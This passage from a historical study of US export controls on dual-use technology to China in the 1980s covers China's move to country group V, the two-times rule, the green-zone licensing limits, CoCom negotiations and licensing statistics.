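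On the other hand, the regulation listed more sensitive fields than the internal papers of that spring, adding power projection and air superiority to the four special mission areas. Both additions matched concerns already in Directive 11 and the Joint Chiefs' assessment. The longer list could have affected civilian sales too. Machinery for making jet engines, for example, does not clearly belong in any of the original four areas, but it could help China build better fighters.

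The 1979 Act applied throughout, and Commerce could not change it by amending its regulations. The Act called for restrictions on exports that could contribute significantly to another country's military potential in a way that would harm American security. Under this wording, officials could accept that an export would improve China's forces and still argue that it did not harm the United States if a stronger China helped to contain the Soviet Union.

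### Zhao Ziyang's warning

Chinese leaders could see that a new group might not bring them much more technology. In May 1983, six months before the move, Premier Zhao Ziyang told Baldrige that China did not want the promise of change without the substance, or to be "in reality a small 'P'" within a big "V". The remark appears in the Commerce Department's *Technology Transfer Policy Towards the People's Republic of China* (1983), a November memo to Baldrige from the under secretary for international trade.

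The under secretary shared the concern and had argued that changing China's group was risky before Washington was sure it could meet the expectations the change would create. Commerce intended to clear the simplest Chinese cases within ten days. But almost every application, including those in the green zone, would still need CoCom's approval, which could take 60 to 90 days or longer.

Zhao's remark separates China's status, meaning the countries Washington grouped it with, from its access, meaning what Chinese buyers could actually obtain and how long they had to wait. The move to group V combined the two.

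Earlier in the year, American officials had treated access and status as separate choices. One option in Baldrige's March paper was to keep China in group P but have Commerce treat most dual-use exports to it much like exports to Britain, Yugoslavia or India. Products on the CoCom, munitions and atomic energy lists would still have needed case-by-case review. According to the paper, this would weaken allied criticism that Washington was taking China out of CoCom's controls entirely.

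Baldrige instead recommended the 75 percent benchmark that became the basis of Wolfowitz's third package in April. The Commerce Department was therefore asking for much more access for China without asking to change its country group. The paper called treating China as a full "Free World" country politically unacceptable.

Wolfowitz described the move from P to V as a symbolic increase in the level of technology, but the science office's report predicted that it would also make the controls far easier to administer and create a presumption that would help resolve some pending cases. This was plausible, since much of the problem lay in officials' caution. The report also said the move would matter politically in Beijing, because China could see itself as one of a group of friendly, non-aligned countries such as India. But it predicted that CoCom's controls would remain an irritant, because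 India and the other members of group V did not face them.

Zhao's description fit some goods better than others. Membership in group V made a difference from the first day for ordinary industrial products that firms could now ship under a general license. For strategic goods, the exceptions had much the same effect as group P, because they set rules for China alone. Any improvement for these goods depended on how high Washington set the technical limits and how quickly CoCom cleared the sales.

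### The same oscilloscope for three buyers

This invented example applies the rules as they stood in 1984. An American firm sells the same $20,000 oscilloscope, an instrument that displays electrical signals, to electronics factories in Bangalore, Shanghai and Leningrad. We assume the oscilloscope has code A and falls within the green zone for China.

The firm needs a validated license for all three sales, even though India is a friendly country in group V. Commerce would normally decide the Indian application alone, and the firm could ship as soon as it had the license. If the firm sold regularly to India through an approved distributor, it might qualify for a distribution license and not have to apply for each sale.

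For the Shanghai factory, Commerce could also decide without consulting the Defense Department, probably within ten days. The State Department would then have to send the case to CoCom in Paris, where it might wait two or three months. The sale would probably go ahead, but the Chinese factory would get its oscilloscope later than the Indian one. If the Shanghai factory wanted another the following year, the firm would need a new license.

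The Leningrad application would also go to Paris if Washington approved it, but there was no green zone for the Soviet Union. The Defense Department could review the case, and officials would ask whether the oscilloscope could contribute significantly to Soviet military potential. The administration was trying to tighten controls on the Soviet Union, so the firm could not count on the presumption of approval it had for China.

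If a cheaper model of the oscilloscope cost $800 and the usual $1,000 limit applied to it, the firm could send it to Bangalore under a general license without applying. It would still need a validated license to send it to Shanghai or Leningrad, so China's place in group V would not spare the firm an application for this sale.

A more advanced oscilloscope could fall outside the green zone. The Defense Department and other agencies would then review the Shanghai application case by case, so the firm's chances would depend heavily on where officials had set the technical limit.

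## Setting the limit on what China could buy

The policy of June 1981 gave licensing officials only a range. China could have "significantly higher technical levels" than before, but still below those for countries such as India. An official reviewing an application for a particular computer needed a specific limit on its speed. The administration first used a formula, the two-times rule, to set such limits. It considered other formulas early in 1983, and that November it turned to separate limits for each kind of product.

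### The two-times rule

The rule set China's limit at twice the level licensed to the Soviet Union before the invasion of Afghanistan, so later sanctions against Moscow would not lower it. If the old Soviet limit for a device was 10 units, China's was 20.

Officials struggled to apply this rule to the control list, which by 1983 had 215 entries and covered well over 100,000 products. The Commerce Department counted 187 entries that might matter for China. After almost two years, Commerce and Defense had agreed on how to apply the rule in 17 of them, and only for 32 of the 110 product categories in those 17. At that pace, the other 170 entries would have taken about 18 more years. The 32 categories accounted for roughly 30 percent of applications to export to China, and officials judged the rest case by case.

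The limit was hard to set partly because few products have a single technical level. Computers made up almost 41 percent of Chinese applications, according to Commerce charts filed with a letter by Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth (1982). For sales to non-communist countries, licensing officers checked the processing data rate, which measures how much information a computer can process per second, and the bus rate, which measures how fast data moves between its parts. For China they checked 14 figures, including memory size, disk speed and the size of the graphic display. Commerce and Defense accepted twice the Soviet level for memory but less than twice for disks and displays, so a computer could pass on one measure and fail on another.

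For some products the Soviet level was zero, so doubling it still allowed China nothing. The United States refused, for example, to sell Moscow any mask aligners, the machines that position a circuit pattern on a silicon wafer during chip-making. Commerce and Defense therefore improvised a limit. China could buy machines for making memory chips that held 4K bits, or about 4,000, and the agencies would consider machines for chips between 4K and 16K case by case. By then, 64K chips were widely available in the free world, and several countries were learning to make 256K chips.

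Even where the agencies applied the rule in full, it could leave China far behind. Analog-to-digital converters turn a continuous signal, such as a radar echo, into numbers a computer can use. China's limit was 100 kilohertz, or roughly 100,000 measurements a second. The most advanced converters in the free world ran at 50,000 kilohertz, 500 times China's limit.

Commerce did not object to every low limit. No country needed special permission to buy American oscilloscopes below 100 megahertz (the higher the number, the faster the signals they can display). Officials could make exceptions for China up to 250 megahertz, which was at most slightly above the Soviet level. Commerce's notes to the charts suggest that 250 megahertz might be the right limit, because nuclear developers widely used faster models.

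When officials approved a product above the two-times limit, they often added conditions that buyers in other countries rarely faced, such as monthly or quarterly site visits.

### The special mission areas

The four special mission areas were nuclear weapons and their delivery, anti-submarine warfare, electronic warfare and intelligence gathering. They came from Directive 11, which the White House issued three months after the two-times rule. Many ordinary products can serve these military purposes, and under the May 1982 guidance, as Baldrige had complained, any contribution to them could count as a major risk.

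In practice, officials could readily approve a product only if its technical level was no more than twice the Soviet limit and nobody could show that it would help China in a special mission area. Suppose the Soviet limit is 10 and a Chinese institute wants a computer rated at 18, which is below China's limit of 20. The application may still fail if a Pentagon reviewer argues that the institute could use the computer to analyze sonar signals. The institute may then have to settle for a computer rated at 10, which the Soviet Union could have bought in 1979.

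The science office's report, which Wolfowitz circulated in April 1983, said the policy had disappointed because the two-times rule, combined with the controls on the mission areas, often resulted in exports to China much like those to the Soviet bloc. China's formal limit was twice as high, but the mission-area controls removed much of that difference for the products where it mattered most.

The Joint Chiefs reached a similar view in July. Vessey judged the mission areas too broad because officials had read them to include basic technologies. The Chiefs wanted to rename them "critical military capabilities" and add power projection and air superiority. Although this lengthened the list, the Chiefs meant it to go with their two-stage test, under which only a few classes of technology would need close review. They also advised dropping the two-times rule altogether.

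### Other formulas

Commerce's March 1983 paper listed three replacements for the rule. China's limit could be five times the Soviet level, 75 percent of the best technology readily available in the free world, or whatever was commonly available in CoCom countries in 1979. The science office's report also mentioned the 75 percent benchmark, along with a limit of four or five times the Soviet level.

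Simple formulas show how these rules differ. Let *S* be the Soviet limit and *W* the free-world level. In this invented example, *S* is 10 and *W* starts at 100 for some product. The table gives China's limit under each rule at the start and after progress in the West doubles *W* to 200 while *S* stays fixed.

| Rule | China's limit when *W* = 100 | Share of *W* | China's limit when *W* = 200 | Share of *W* |
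|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2*S* | 20 | 20% | 20 | 10% |
| 4*S* | 40 | 40% | 40 | 20% |
| 5*S* | 50 | 50% | 50 | 25% |
| 0.75*W* | 75 | 75% | 150 | 75% |

Under the two-times rule, *S* could never rise, because it referred to sales made before 1980. So each advance in Western electronics widened the gap between what China could buy and what India could buy, although nobody in Washington had decided to tighten the policy. A limit based on what was available in 1979 would have become outdated in the same way.

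A larger multiple would have raised China's limit once without stopping this drift. Its effect would also have varied greatly by product. For converters, China's limit of 100 kilohertz implies a Soviet limit of 50. Five times that is 250 kilohertz, or 0.5 percent of the free-world level. If the Soviet limit for another product were 30 percent of *W*, five times that would be 150 percent of *W*, which is no restriction. For mask aligners, the Soviet limit was zero, so a larger multiple would still have given China a limit of zero.

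The 75 percent benchmark avoids these problems. It would have raised the limit for converters to 37,500 kilohertz, and it works even when Moscow can buy nothing. But the limit would have gone up with every Western advance, without anyone asking what the new level would let China's forces do. This is probably part of why the working group warned of long-term security risks.

The benchmark was also hard to define. Officials would have had to measure the free-world level for each product and keep the figures up to date. Some technologies advance in steps. Memory chips, for example, came in sizes of 4K, 16K, 64K and 256K. If the free-world level was 64K, a three-quarters limit would have been 48K. No chip came in that size, so the rule would in effect have held China to 16K, a quarter of the free-world level.

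Baldrige still favoured the benchmark, but he also had to say what it would mean inside the special mission areas. His paper offered two options. If the benchmark were a floor, officials would license everything below it without exception and consider products above it individually. If it were a ceiling, they would refuse everything above it and check products below it for major risks. Suppose the limit were 75, and two pieces of equipment useful in electronic warfare were rated at 70 and 90. With a floor, officials would license the first automatically and review the second. With a ceiling, they would review the first and refuse the second.

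Baldrige chose the floor, which would have given the Pentagon no grounds to block a product below the benchmark, even in the fields that worried it most. But Commerce and Defense would still have had to turn the benchmark into figures for each entry in the control list, and he asked the president to make them finish by 15 May. That deadline gave them less than seven weeks for a task much like the one they had failed to complete in almost two years.

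### The green, yellow and red zones

The guidelines of November 1983 developed from a suggestion in the annex to Wolfowitz's memo and used neither *S* nor *W*. Under that suggestion, Commerce would publish a green line and a red line for every item on the control list and update them each year. The two lines divided products into three zones.

| Zone | What it contained | How officials treated applications |
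|---|---|---|
| Green | Products posing minimal security risk, up to a technical limit | Commerce normally approved them without consulting other agencies |
| Yellow, also called intermediate | Very advanced technology | Defense and other agencies reviewed them case by case, with a presumption of approval unless they posed a clear threat |
| Red | The most advanced technology, with direct uses in advanced weapons | Strong presumption of denial |

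Setting the limits product by product made it possible to sell China types of goods that Moscow could not buy at all. Equipment for making semiconductors was one of the first seven green-zone areas, although Moscow could buy no American mask aligners, which are used to make chips. The other six were computers, computerized instruments, microcircuits, electronic instruments, recording equipment and oscilloscopes. Nimmo reports that Commerce officials expected 75 percent of Chinese applications to fall in the green zone. This was plausible because demand was concentrated in a few categories. In Commerce's earlier charts, six entries in the control list accounted for three quarters of Chinese applications.

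A fixed green line falls behind Western technology just as a multiple of *S* does. If the line is at 60 and the free-world level doubles from 100 to 200, the line drops from 60 to 30 percent of that level. The administration tried to prevent this by having a senior group under the National Security Council review the zones every quarter. China's access would keep up only if the agencies kept agreeing to move the lines.

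In early 1986, after an agreement among the CoCom allies, the zone was widened to cover products in 27 categories, and it later reached 30. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Transfer to China* (1987) lists the 27, which included lasers, robots, civilian aircraft, tooling for fiber-optic connectors and numerically controlled equipment (machinery that follows programmed instructions). They also included underwater detection equipment, even though anti-submarine warfare was a special mission area. The count somewhat exaggerates the loosening, because only certain items in each category qualified.

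The wider zone also kept fewer applications away from other agencies than officials had hoped. Commerce handled 70 percent of completed Chinese cases on its own in both the first quarter of 1985 and the last quarter of 1986, and 78 percent early in 1987. The first seven areas already included the products that China ordered most, so adding less popular ones could not change the total much. Exporters may also have applied to sell more advanced models as the limits rose.

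The red zone's scope was harder to establish because its list of products was secret, and accounts differ slightly. Lee writes that firms could not export these products even to America's closest allies, while the official Nimmo quotes said only that the United States usually would not share them. On either account, the red zone did little to set China apart from other friendly countries, which normally could not buy such products either.

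Commerce and Defense later disagreed over whether a red zone still existed. If it did, an exporter seeking to sell a very advanced product had to overcome a presumption of denial. Otherwise, everything above the green line carried a presumption of approval, and the Pentagon had to show why a sale was dangerous. Exporters could not settle the question by looking up the product in a secret list. Even without a red zone, the Pentagon could still have cited the six sensitive fields in the published regulation.

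### How fast a computer China could have

The limits on computers were based mainly on processing data rate, measured in megabits (millions of bits) per second. The 1983 guidelines put most medium-sized mainframes with rates of up to 155 megabits per second in the green zone, which meant quick treatment. Previously, even a computer rated at 32 megabits per second, about a fifth of the new limit, had needed a long review by several agencies.

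Most 16-bit microcomputers then on sale could also be exported routinely. Under the old policy, agencies had spent a long time reviewing applications to export them and had usually refused.

The administration also cut the number of technical limits for a computer from 14 to five. A product had to meet all of them, so fewer limits meant fewer reasons to send an application for review. If a typical computer had a 95 percent chance of meeting each limit, and the chances were independent, it would meet all 14 about 49 percent of the time and all five about 77 percent of the time. The actual difference would have been smaller, because the chances are related. Fast computers, for example, also tend to have large memories.

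A second set of computer limits, not specific to China, took effect on 1 January 1985, after CoCom's members agreed to stop controlling small computers already on sale around the world. Lachica (1985), in *Controls on Exports Of Some Computers Are Lifted by U.S*, reported that computers no longer needed a license if they processed fewer than 2 million bits per second and had no more than 1.15 million bits of memory (about 144,000 characters of text). The Apple II and the Radio Shack TRS-80, both popular home computers, qualified.

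Together with the 1983 guidelines, this created three levels of control for China. A home computer needed no license. A computer between 2 and 155 megabits per second needed one, but Commerce could approve it without the other agencies if it met the other limits and CoCom consented. Applications for faster computers went to the other agencies. China had an advantage over the Soviet Union only on the computers that needed a license, since the allies had removed controls on home computers for everyone.

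The new rules also set limits for computers inside other products. The limit was 28 million bits per second if the computer was an integral part of the product, and 5 million if someone could remove it without impairing the product's function. In both cases the product itself had to be free of controls. For example, a laboratory instrument containing a computer rated at 10 million bits per second would need no license if the computer was permanently built in, but would need one if the computer was removable.

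Roger Grossel, a member of a technical committee that advised Commerce, expected complaints about restrictions on reprogramming. He told Lachica that the rules would be only as liberal as licensing officials' interpretation of them. The Commerce official in charge of export administration conceded that his department might have to clarify some of the rules.

### Published limits and individual judgment

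Exporters had good reason to want published limits, because the administration's licensing decisions in 1982 had been hard to predict. According to Nimmo, the administration tightened licensing for China in the middle of the year after intelligence reports of technology leaking to China and the Soviet Union. In September it licensed the sale to China of a sophisticated computer of a type used in the United States to simulate missile flights. A firm deciding whether to bid for a Chinese contract could have drawn opposite conclusions from the two decisions. With a published limit, it could compare its product's specifications with the rules before negotiating.

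But a product's speed reveals little about how a buyer will use it, and some military uses do not need a fast computer. In December 1982 Keyworth wrote to Commerce in support of selling China a HYSHARE 700, whose hardware dated from the mid-1970s. The agencies were arguing over its analog computers, which had twice the capability of those in a downgraded version already approved for China. Analog computers represent quantities as voltages instead of digits, so a limit in bits per second would have been a poor way to measure their capability.

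Keyworth accepted that the computer could help China calculate missile trajectories. He argued that this would hardly harm the United States, because China's missiles helped, if only marginally, to deter the Soviet Union. If officials rejected every request with any possible military value, he wrote, they could not carry out the president's policy. The mission areas included the delivery of nuclear weapons, so applying them strictly would have ruled out the sale. Keyworth was weighing how much the computer would help China and whom that help would threaten, neither of which a technical limit could measure.

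His argument also shows the weakness of relying on individual judgment. It depended on China's missiles remaining aimed mainly at the Soviet Union, but the same computer could also calculate a trajectory to Los Angeles. Another official could have looked at the same evidence and refused the sale. Case-by-case review let officials raise such questions, but it also made the result depend on which officials reviewed the sale and how much risk they would accept.

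The Office of Technology Assessment's report shows how few technologies are clearly easy or clearly futile to control. It sorted the main technologies used in anti-submarine warfare by how easily a buyer could get them commercially. Quiet machinery and the domes that house a submarine's sonar had no commercial version, so the United States could control them easily. Corrosion resistance and minicomputer design were so widely available that controls were futile. Other technologies, such as microelectronics and spectrum analyzers, fell in between because they had less sophisticated civilian versions.

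A spectrum analyzer breaks a signal into its component frequencies. Engineers use it to test electronic equipment, and a navy can use it to identify a submarine from its noise. American firms often sold analyzers to China, including advanced ones that would have been useful for hunting submarines. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that moderately loosening the controls on analyzers would not seriously affect American security, partly because China would find the instruments extremely hard to copy. But it said the decision should also consider the other technologies China was getting and China's growing ability to use them.

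Neither case-by-case review nor the zone system handled the combined risk of several purchases well. A reviewer who took applications one at a time could approve each analyzer, computer and sonar part as a small risk and miss the risk they posed together. Under the zone system, officials could consider the combination when they set the green line for analyzers, but after that, every analyzer below the line could go to China without Pentagon review, whatever else the buyer had ordered.

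## Getting CoCom's other members to agree

The green line of November 1983 set out which sales American officials should approve quickly, but it did not bind CoCom. A sale that Washington cleared in days could still wait for months in Paris, where any member could block it.

Lionel Olmer, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, warned Baldrige in a memo of 10 November that the new policy was "in danger of foundering" because the allies were not ready to accept it. American officials had briefed the allies but had not yet shown them exactly which products Washington wanted to release. The officials had been waiting for China's written assurance against diversion, which arrived only that week.

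### The queue in Paris

More than 400 Chinese cases were already pending in CoCom, over five months' work at the 1983 rate. Olmer thought the yearly load might well rise from 890 cases in 1983 to 4,000 in 1984. If it had, and the committee had still cleared only about 890 a year, the backlog would have grown by some 3,100 in twelve months. CoCom's members were trying to find temporary technical staff for the Paris headquarters, but Olmer doubted that this would be enough. He wrote that the system could become "dysfunctional early in 1984" unless political leaders stepped in.

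His forecast was not far off. CoCom had to review 3,200 sales to China in 1984, according to the *45th Quarterly Report to the Congress and the Trade Policy Committee* (Cameron, Pogany and colleagues, 1986), a US International Trade Commission review of trade with communist countries. That figure covers all the members, whereas Olmer may have meant American cases alone. Cases piled up because CoCom had a small staff and its decisions had to be unanimous.

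Faster work in Washington then lengthened CoCom's queue in Paris. Early in 1985 the Commerce Department set up a special unit for applications to export to China. According to Cameron and colleagues, the unit almost eliminated the American backlog and cut many reviews to a few weeks. But most of the approved cases still had to go to CoCom for review.

Olmer wanted CoCom to adopt its own green list or something equivalent. One option was national discretion, under which each member could approve sales below an agreed technical level without asking the others.

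### A French official's doubts

On 8 November Olmer raised the idea with a French official in Paris, whom he described as experienced and committed to CoCom. The official's objections were more serious than the commercial selfishness or fear of antagonizing Moscow that Olmer had been led to believe was holding the allies back.

The European official worried about what China would become in five, ten or fifteen years, and said that Washington had not explained how it expected China to behave. The official asked, "What is the U.S. up to?", and Olmer took the puzzlement to be genuine. The Joint Chiefs had raised a similar concern in July.

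The official also believed that China was seeking military technology through purchases presented as civilian. A Chinese vice minister for the electronics industry had recently given French officials and companies a list of a few hundred telecommunications items that were clearly relevant to the military, while explaining that the ministry had little to do with telecommunications.

Another objection was practical: a separate list for China would speed up Chinese cases but might slow down all the others. CoCom's control list covered about 200,000 items, and the members had made little progress in cutting it. The official said the United States had more than 100 times as many Chinese applications pending as any other member. Europeans could easily conclude that Washington wanted to change the rules to benefit its own exporters.

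The official's last point was the hardest to answer. Washington wanted to keep a huge list of controlled goods for the Soviet bloc while large amounts of technology went to China. The official suggested that much of what the Americans proposed to sell China could perhaps be sold to the Soviet Union too without any strategic risk.

The Americans would have replied with the counterweight argument, but that could persuade only a government that shared their view of China. The official was also right about some products, as CoCom showed when it later lifted controls on small home computers for every destination.

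These were one person's private views, and Olmer offered them only as possibly representative. They also suited his argument, since he had warned against changing China's country group before the allies agreed. But he had another reason to take them seriously, because the United States was asking the same governments to tighten controls on Moscow, and he thought strengthening CoCom might be an even more fundamental goal than the new China policy. If the allies became cynical about American motives, both goals could suffer.

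### The agreement of 1985

CoCom's members first tried to handle requests to sell to China more quickly. A high-level meeting approved the change in February 1985, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* (1987).

The same meeting ratified the control list review, which had freed the small computers and so settled a ten-year argument. This partly met the French official's complaint about the Soviet list, but the members also added certain machine tools, robotics, dry docks and software to the list.

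Even with quicker handling, every Chinese case still went to the committee. Late in 1985, at American initiative, the members agreed to national discretion over green-zone goods, which meant a government could approve a sale to China itself and only notify the committee. The Wall Street Journal's *Cocom agrees to ease some export to China* (1985) appeared on 17 December, and the Commerce Department amended its regulations ten days later. The wider green zone covered 27 of the 120 categories on CoCom's list. The members still reviewed more advanced dual-use goods, arms and nuclear exports together.

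CoCom already had a way of doing this. The National Academies' *Glossary* describes notes on some control-list entries that identified goods a member could approve for a controlled destination on its own authority. This national discretion avoided the French official's practical objection by taking many Chinese cases out of the queue, which left the committee more time for the rest. Merely giving Chinese cases priority would have moved them ahead of other cases in the same queue.

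The agreement also eased an old dispute over re-exports. Under the new American rules, if an American firm shipped a green-zone instrument to West Germany, the West German government could license its resale to China, and the seller did not need a second American license.

Washington gave up some control over its allies' exports to China in return for speed. Until 1985 the United States could veto a Japanese or French sale of any listed product to China, but it could no longer do so for green-zone goods. This mattered little as long as Washington let its own firms sell the same things, but it would matter if American policy changed and the allies' did not.

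The allies had become less worried about Moscow's reaction. In 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment found that concern about Soviet repercussions was preventing preferential treatment for China. By 1987 it reported that such treatment had not been an obstacle. European governments thought China was too far behind the Soviet Union to gain the same military advantage from advanced imports, and unlikely to pass them to Moscow. They also had a commercial interest, since national discretion sped up their own firms' sales as well as American ones.

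### What happened to the caseload

American officials expected the agreement to halve the number of sales to China that CoCom handled. The monthly number of Chinese cases that the United States sent to CoCom at first fell by almost three-quarters, from 237 in January 1986 to 64 in August, according to the Office of Technology Assessment.

The number of American cases waiting for an answer fell more slowly and then began to rise again.

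| Month | American cases for China pending in CoCom | American cases for other countries pending in CoCom |
|---|---|---|
| January 1986 | 267 | 23 |
| June 1986 | 153 | 34 |
| December 1986 | 116 | 43 |
| January 1987 | 143 | 31 |
| April 1987 | 187 | 63 |

The Office of Technology Assessment contradicts itself on these figures. Its summary lists 287 Chinese cases as submitted to CoCom in January 1986 and 187 in April 1987. But 187 is also the number pending in April 1987, and 287 differs by only one digit from the 267 pending in January 1986. The Office therefore probably reported pending cases as new ones in its summary and misprinted 267 as 287. If so, new submissions fell by almost three quarters between January and August 1986, while the number pending fell by 57 percent over the year and then regained almost half of the drop by April 1987.

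CoCom's processing times followed a similar course. The average for a Chinese case fell from 77 days in January 1986 to 56 in June, but in the first quarter of 1987 it was 81 days, slightly longer than when the agreement took effect. The average rose partly because the agreement had removed the easier cases from CoCom, leaving mostly harder ones, so the rise does not mean that the agreement failed. If half of all cases had taken 40 days and the other half 110, the average would have been 75. Once the quicker half no longer went to CoCom, the average would have risen to 110 even though no case took longer. The growing backlog of early 1987 probably also lengthened the wait.

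By then CoCom was no longer the main cause of delay for American exporters. In January 1987 the Office of Technology Assessment found 809 applications for exports to China that were more than 60 days old. Most were still with the Commerce Department, and almost 20 percent were in CoCom. The applications in CoCom were larger than average, accounting for more than $218 million of the $806 million total.

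In December 1986, Chinese cases that went from the Commerce Department to other agencies or to CoCom took more than 200 days on average. A case that spent 80 of those days at CoCom in Paris would still have spent about 120 in Washington. The allies had agreed to let green-zone goods through quickly, but American agencies still had to agree among themselves on goods above the green line.

### Were the allies laxer?

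American companies often complained that their competitors in Japan and Western Europe faced looser controls. They were right about speed. The Office of Technology Assessment found that other governments could generally decide on export licenses within a few weeks, even for sophisticated dual-use goods, while the United States frequently took months and sometimes years.

| Country | Who reviewed sensitive sales | How the system worked |
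|---|---|---|
| Japan | Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) | Firms usually consulted officials before drawing up a contract, so the formal review was often quick |
| West Germany | Foreign Office and Economics Ministry | Firms could export unless a control applied, and could sue the government over a refusal |
| France | Customs, with the foreign and defense ministries | Officials conferred often, perhaps several times a week, and also considered the effect on French industry |
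| Britain | Department of Trade and Industry, with the foreign and defense ministries | Officials usually agreed quickly and occasionally referred a case to ministers |

These governments also asked less of exporters. Only the United States controlled goods outside CoCom's list, and only it required licenses for re-exports of its products. Japan required documents for sensitive exports but did not check whether the buyer later passed the goods on.

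The more serious charge was that the allies approved sales that CoCom's rules forbade. American semiconductor equipment makers had complained since early 1984 that they could not sell China single-wafer plasma etching systems, which use electrically charged gas to cut circuit patterns into silicon. They said other CoCom countries had approved such sales. Other American firms could not get licenses to exhibit digital optical transmitters and receivers in China, although Japanese firms showed similar products at a Shanghai trade fair in 1986.

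Differences like these could arise without anyone breaking the rules, because two governments could interpret the same CoCom technical limit differently. Some members published the 1985 changes and others did not, so a company could not always find out what its competitors were allowed to sell. The National Academies' panel found that when the rules were unclear, American firms tended to turn down the business or apply for a license, while foreign firms were more likely to accept the order and ship.

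The Office of Technology Assessment could not document any case of an allied government knowingly evading the rules, or a pattern of major differences in how strict the controls were. It found some signs of restraint in Japan. The trade ministry, MITI, made a company modify equipment for manufacturing video recorders before exporting it to China, to protect sensitive technology. The ministry reportedly also forced changes to a software training program because part of it dealt with computer graphics of military value.

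In May 1987 the Japanese government ordered Toshiba Machine to suspend sales to communist countries after discovering that the company had sold the Soviet Union militarily critical machine tools without permission. The case shows that a company could get around Japanese controls, but it reveals little about how MITI judged sales to China.

The lack of proof is not conclusive, because CoCom's discussions were confidential and the companies that complained offered little hard evidence. The 1985 agreement may also have widened the gap in green-zone goods. In an account of the panel's discussions in Europe, the National Academies suggested that most European countries might give only minimal review to products they could approve at national discretion. The agreement put many sales to China in that category, while American firms still needed a validated license for each one. Washington had asked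 for the change to help its own exporters, but the change may have helped their European competitors more.

The allies, in turn, suspected the United States of seeking a commercial advantage. It had loosened its rules for China in 1983, before CoCom agreed to any change, and foreign suppliers said this gave American firms a head start. The United States also submitted most of the requests for exceptions to CoCom's embargo, which people abroad often saw as an attempt to get into the market first and Americans saw as proof that they followed the rules more faithfully. The National Academies' panel looked for evidence that Washington had used the process for unfair commercial advantage and found none. The United States had also kept submitting its Chinese cases to CoCom in Paris after 1983 whenever the rules required it.

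Secrecy added to the distrust on both sides. CoCom had no computerized file of past decisions that members could consult. Smaller governments often asked their own companies for technical advice on other members' applications, which raised suspicions that they were passing commercial intelligence to competitors. The panel recommended publishing more information about approvals and refusals after a delay of perhaps six months, with commercially useful details removed.

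### Should CoCom stop reviewing sales to China?

By 1987 there was informal talk in Europe of taking exports to China out of CoCom altogether. Among the advantages the Office of Technology Assessment saw were that this would show the West fully accepted China as a trading partner, and that it could be expected to increase trade in products above the green line. The office had also concluded that selling dual-use technology would have only a limited effect on China's military strength in the near term, which weakened the case for joint review.

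The benefit to American companies was less certain. The office expected most of the gain to come from faster review within the US government, not from removing differences between the allies. But leaving CoCom would not by itself have settled the disputes between the Commerce and Defense departments. The US could also have kept its own controls on China, which would have left American firms facing restrictions that their competitors did not.

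CoCom also reviewed a growing number of arms sales. The United States sent it 80 applications to sell China military equipment between 1981 and mid-1985, and another 70 in the following year. The members could have kept joint review of arms while ending it for dual-use goods, but they would have lost a regular occasion to work out a common policy on the civilian technology that China most wanted.

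The strongest objection was that China might change course. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that if China moved toward an alliance with the Soviet Union, for example, it could be difficult to persuade CoCom's members to bring China back under review.

CoCom's voting rule could have made it as hard to tighten controls on China again as it had been to loosen them. The members had to agree unanimously to add anything to the control list, just as they did to remove it. If restoring controls on China had required the same consent, one government with a profitable Chinese trade could have prevented it. Washington could have moved China back to a stricter country group by amending its own regulations, but that would not have stopped Japanese or French sales.

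The Office of Technology Assessment suggested a more gradual course, in which the United States could lead in removing products from CoCom's controls on China once they were no longer state of the art or were already widely available there. This would prevent another backlog from forcing a hurried change, while keeping China under CoCom's system of controls. Exports to China were still subject to CoCom review when the Chinese army crushed the Beijing protests in June 1989.

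## What was licensed, and what it did for China's armed forces

Washington approved licenses for $374 million of exports to China in 1980, $5.49 billion in 1985 and $3.37 billion in 1986, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. License applications rose from about 4,300 in 1983 to 10,200 in 1985. China actually bought far less than the approved licenses allowed.

### Licenses and shipments

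Computers and civilian aircraft account for almost all of the rise in 1985 and the fall in 1986.

| Value of approved licenses for China ($ million) | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | 1,164 | 3,897 | 2,694 |
| Civilian aircraft and helicopters | 164 | 1,025 | 117 |
| Everything else | 676 | 571 | 555 |
| Total | 2,004 | 5,493 | 3,366 |

Equipment for making semiconductors made up more than 60 percent of the total in 1980. In 1986, computers made up 80 percent. Approvals outside computers and aircraft did not rise in 1986, which is a little surprising because the expanded green zone took effect early that year. The wider zone may have made those licenses quicker to get, but it did not immediately produce more business.

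Total American exports to China were $3.86 billion in 1985, and the export licenses approved that year were worth 42 percent more. The gap was widest in computers. Officials approved $3.9 billion of computer exports, while firms shipped about $187 million of computers and office machines, roughly a twentieth of the approved value.

Several firms often sought licenses for the same sale. If four American companies bid to sell a Chinese ministry one $5 million computer and all four get licenses, the statistics record $20 million in approvals for a sale worth at most $5 million. If the ministry then cannot find the foreign currency, there is no sale. Firms faced no penalty for leaving a license unused, and some applied repeatedly for similar equipment to document what officials would accept. Buyers also lost interest while they waited.

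Other explanations for the gap matter less. Licenses for demonstration equipment and for re-exports of American goods from third countries were worth under $100 million in 1986. Some firms shipped goods the year after they got the license, but this cannot explain much of the gap either, since total exports to China fell to $3.1 billion in 1986. Even firms that used their licenses shipped less than they were allowed to. In 1986 exporters returned 2,688 used licenses to the Commerce Department, which covered $761 million of goods, of which they had shipped $483 million.

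Some early accounts of the 1983 reform seem to have missed this distinction. Lee writes that the United States exported $2.8 billion of high technology to China in the first eleven months of 1984, compared with $1.1 billion in all of 1983. The larger figure can hardly refer to shipments, because in 1985, after another year of growth, the sectors that the controls mainly affected exported only about $1.0 to $1.3 billion to China. Lee's figures on approvals are more useful. The Commerce Department approved 1,163 applications for technology exports, worth $315 million, in the first quarter of 1984, up from 555 worth $61 million a year earlier, but total exports to China grew only 10 percent in the first half of 1984.

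Sales of advanced equipment to China rose as the controls loosened. From 1984 to 1985, shipments of computers and office machines rose 85 percent, and shipments of telecommunications equipment rose 72 percent. But a fall in farm exports outweighed the gains in machinery, and the United States sold less to China in 1986 than it had in 1980.

### Few refusals, long delays

American officials almost never formally refused an application to export civilian technology to China, but they returned many "without action", usually because they wanted more information.

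| Month | Applications completed | Approved | Denied | Returned without action | Average days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1985 | 911 | 70% | 0.1% | 29% | 83 |
| January 1986 | 786 | 75% | 0.3% | 24% | 74 |
| June 1986 | 609 | 87% | 0.2% | 13% | 60 |
| December 1986 | 411 | 89% | 1.2% | 9% | 77 |

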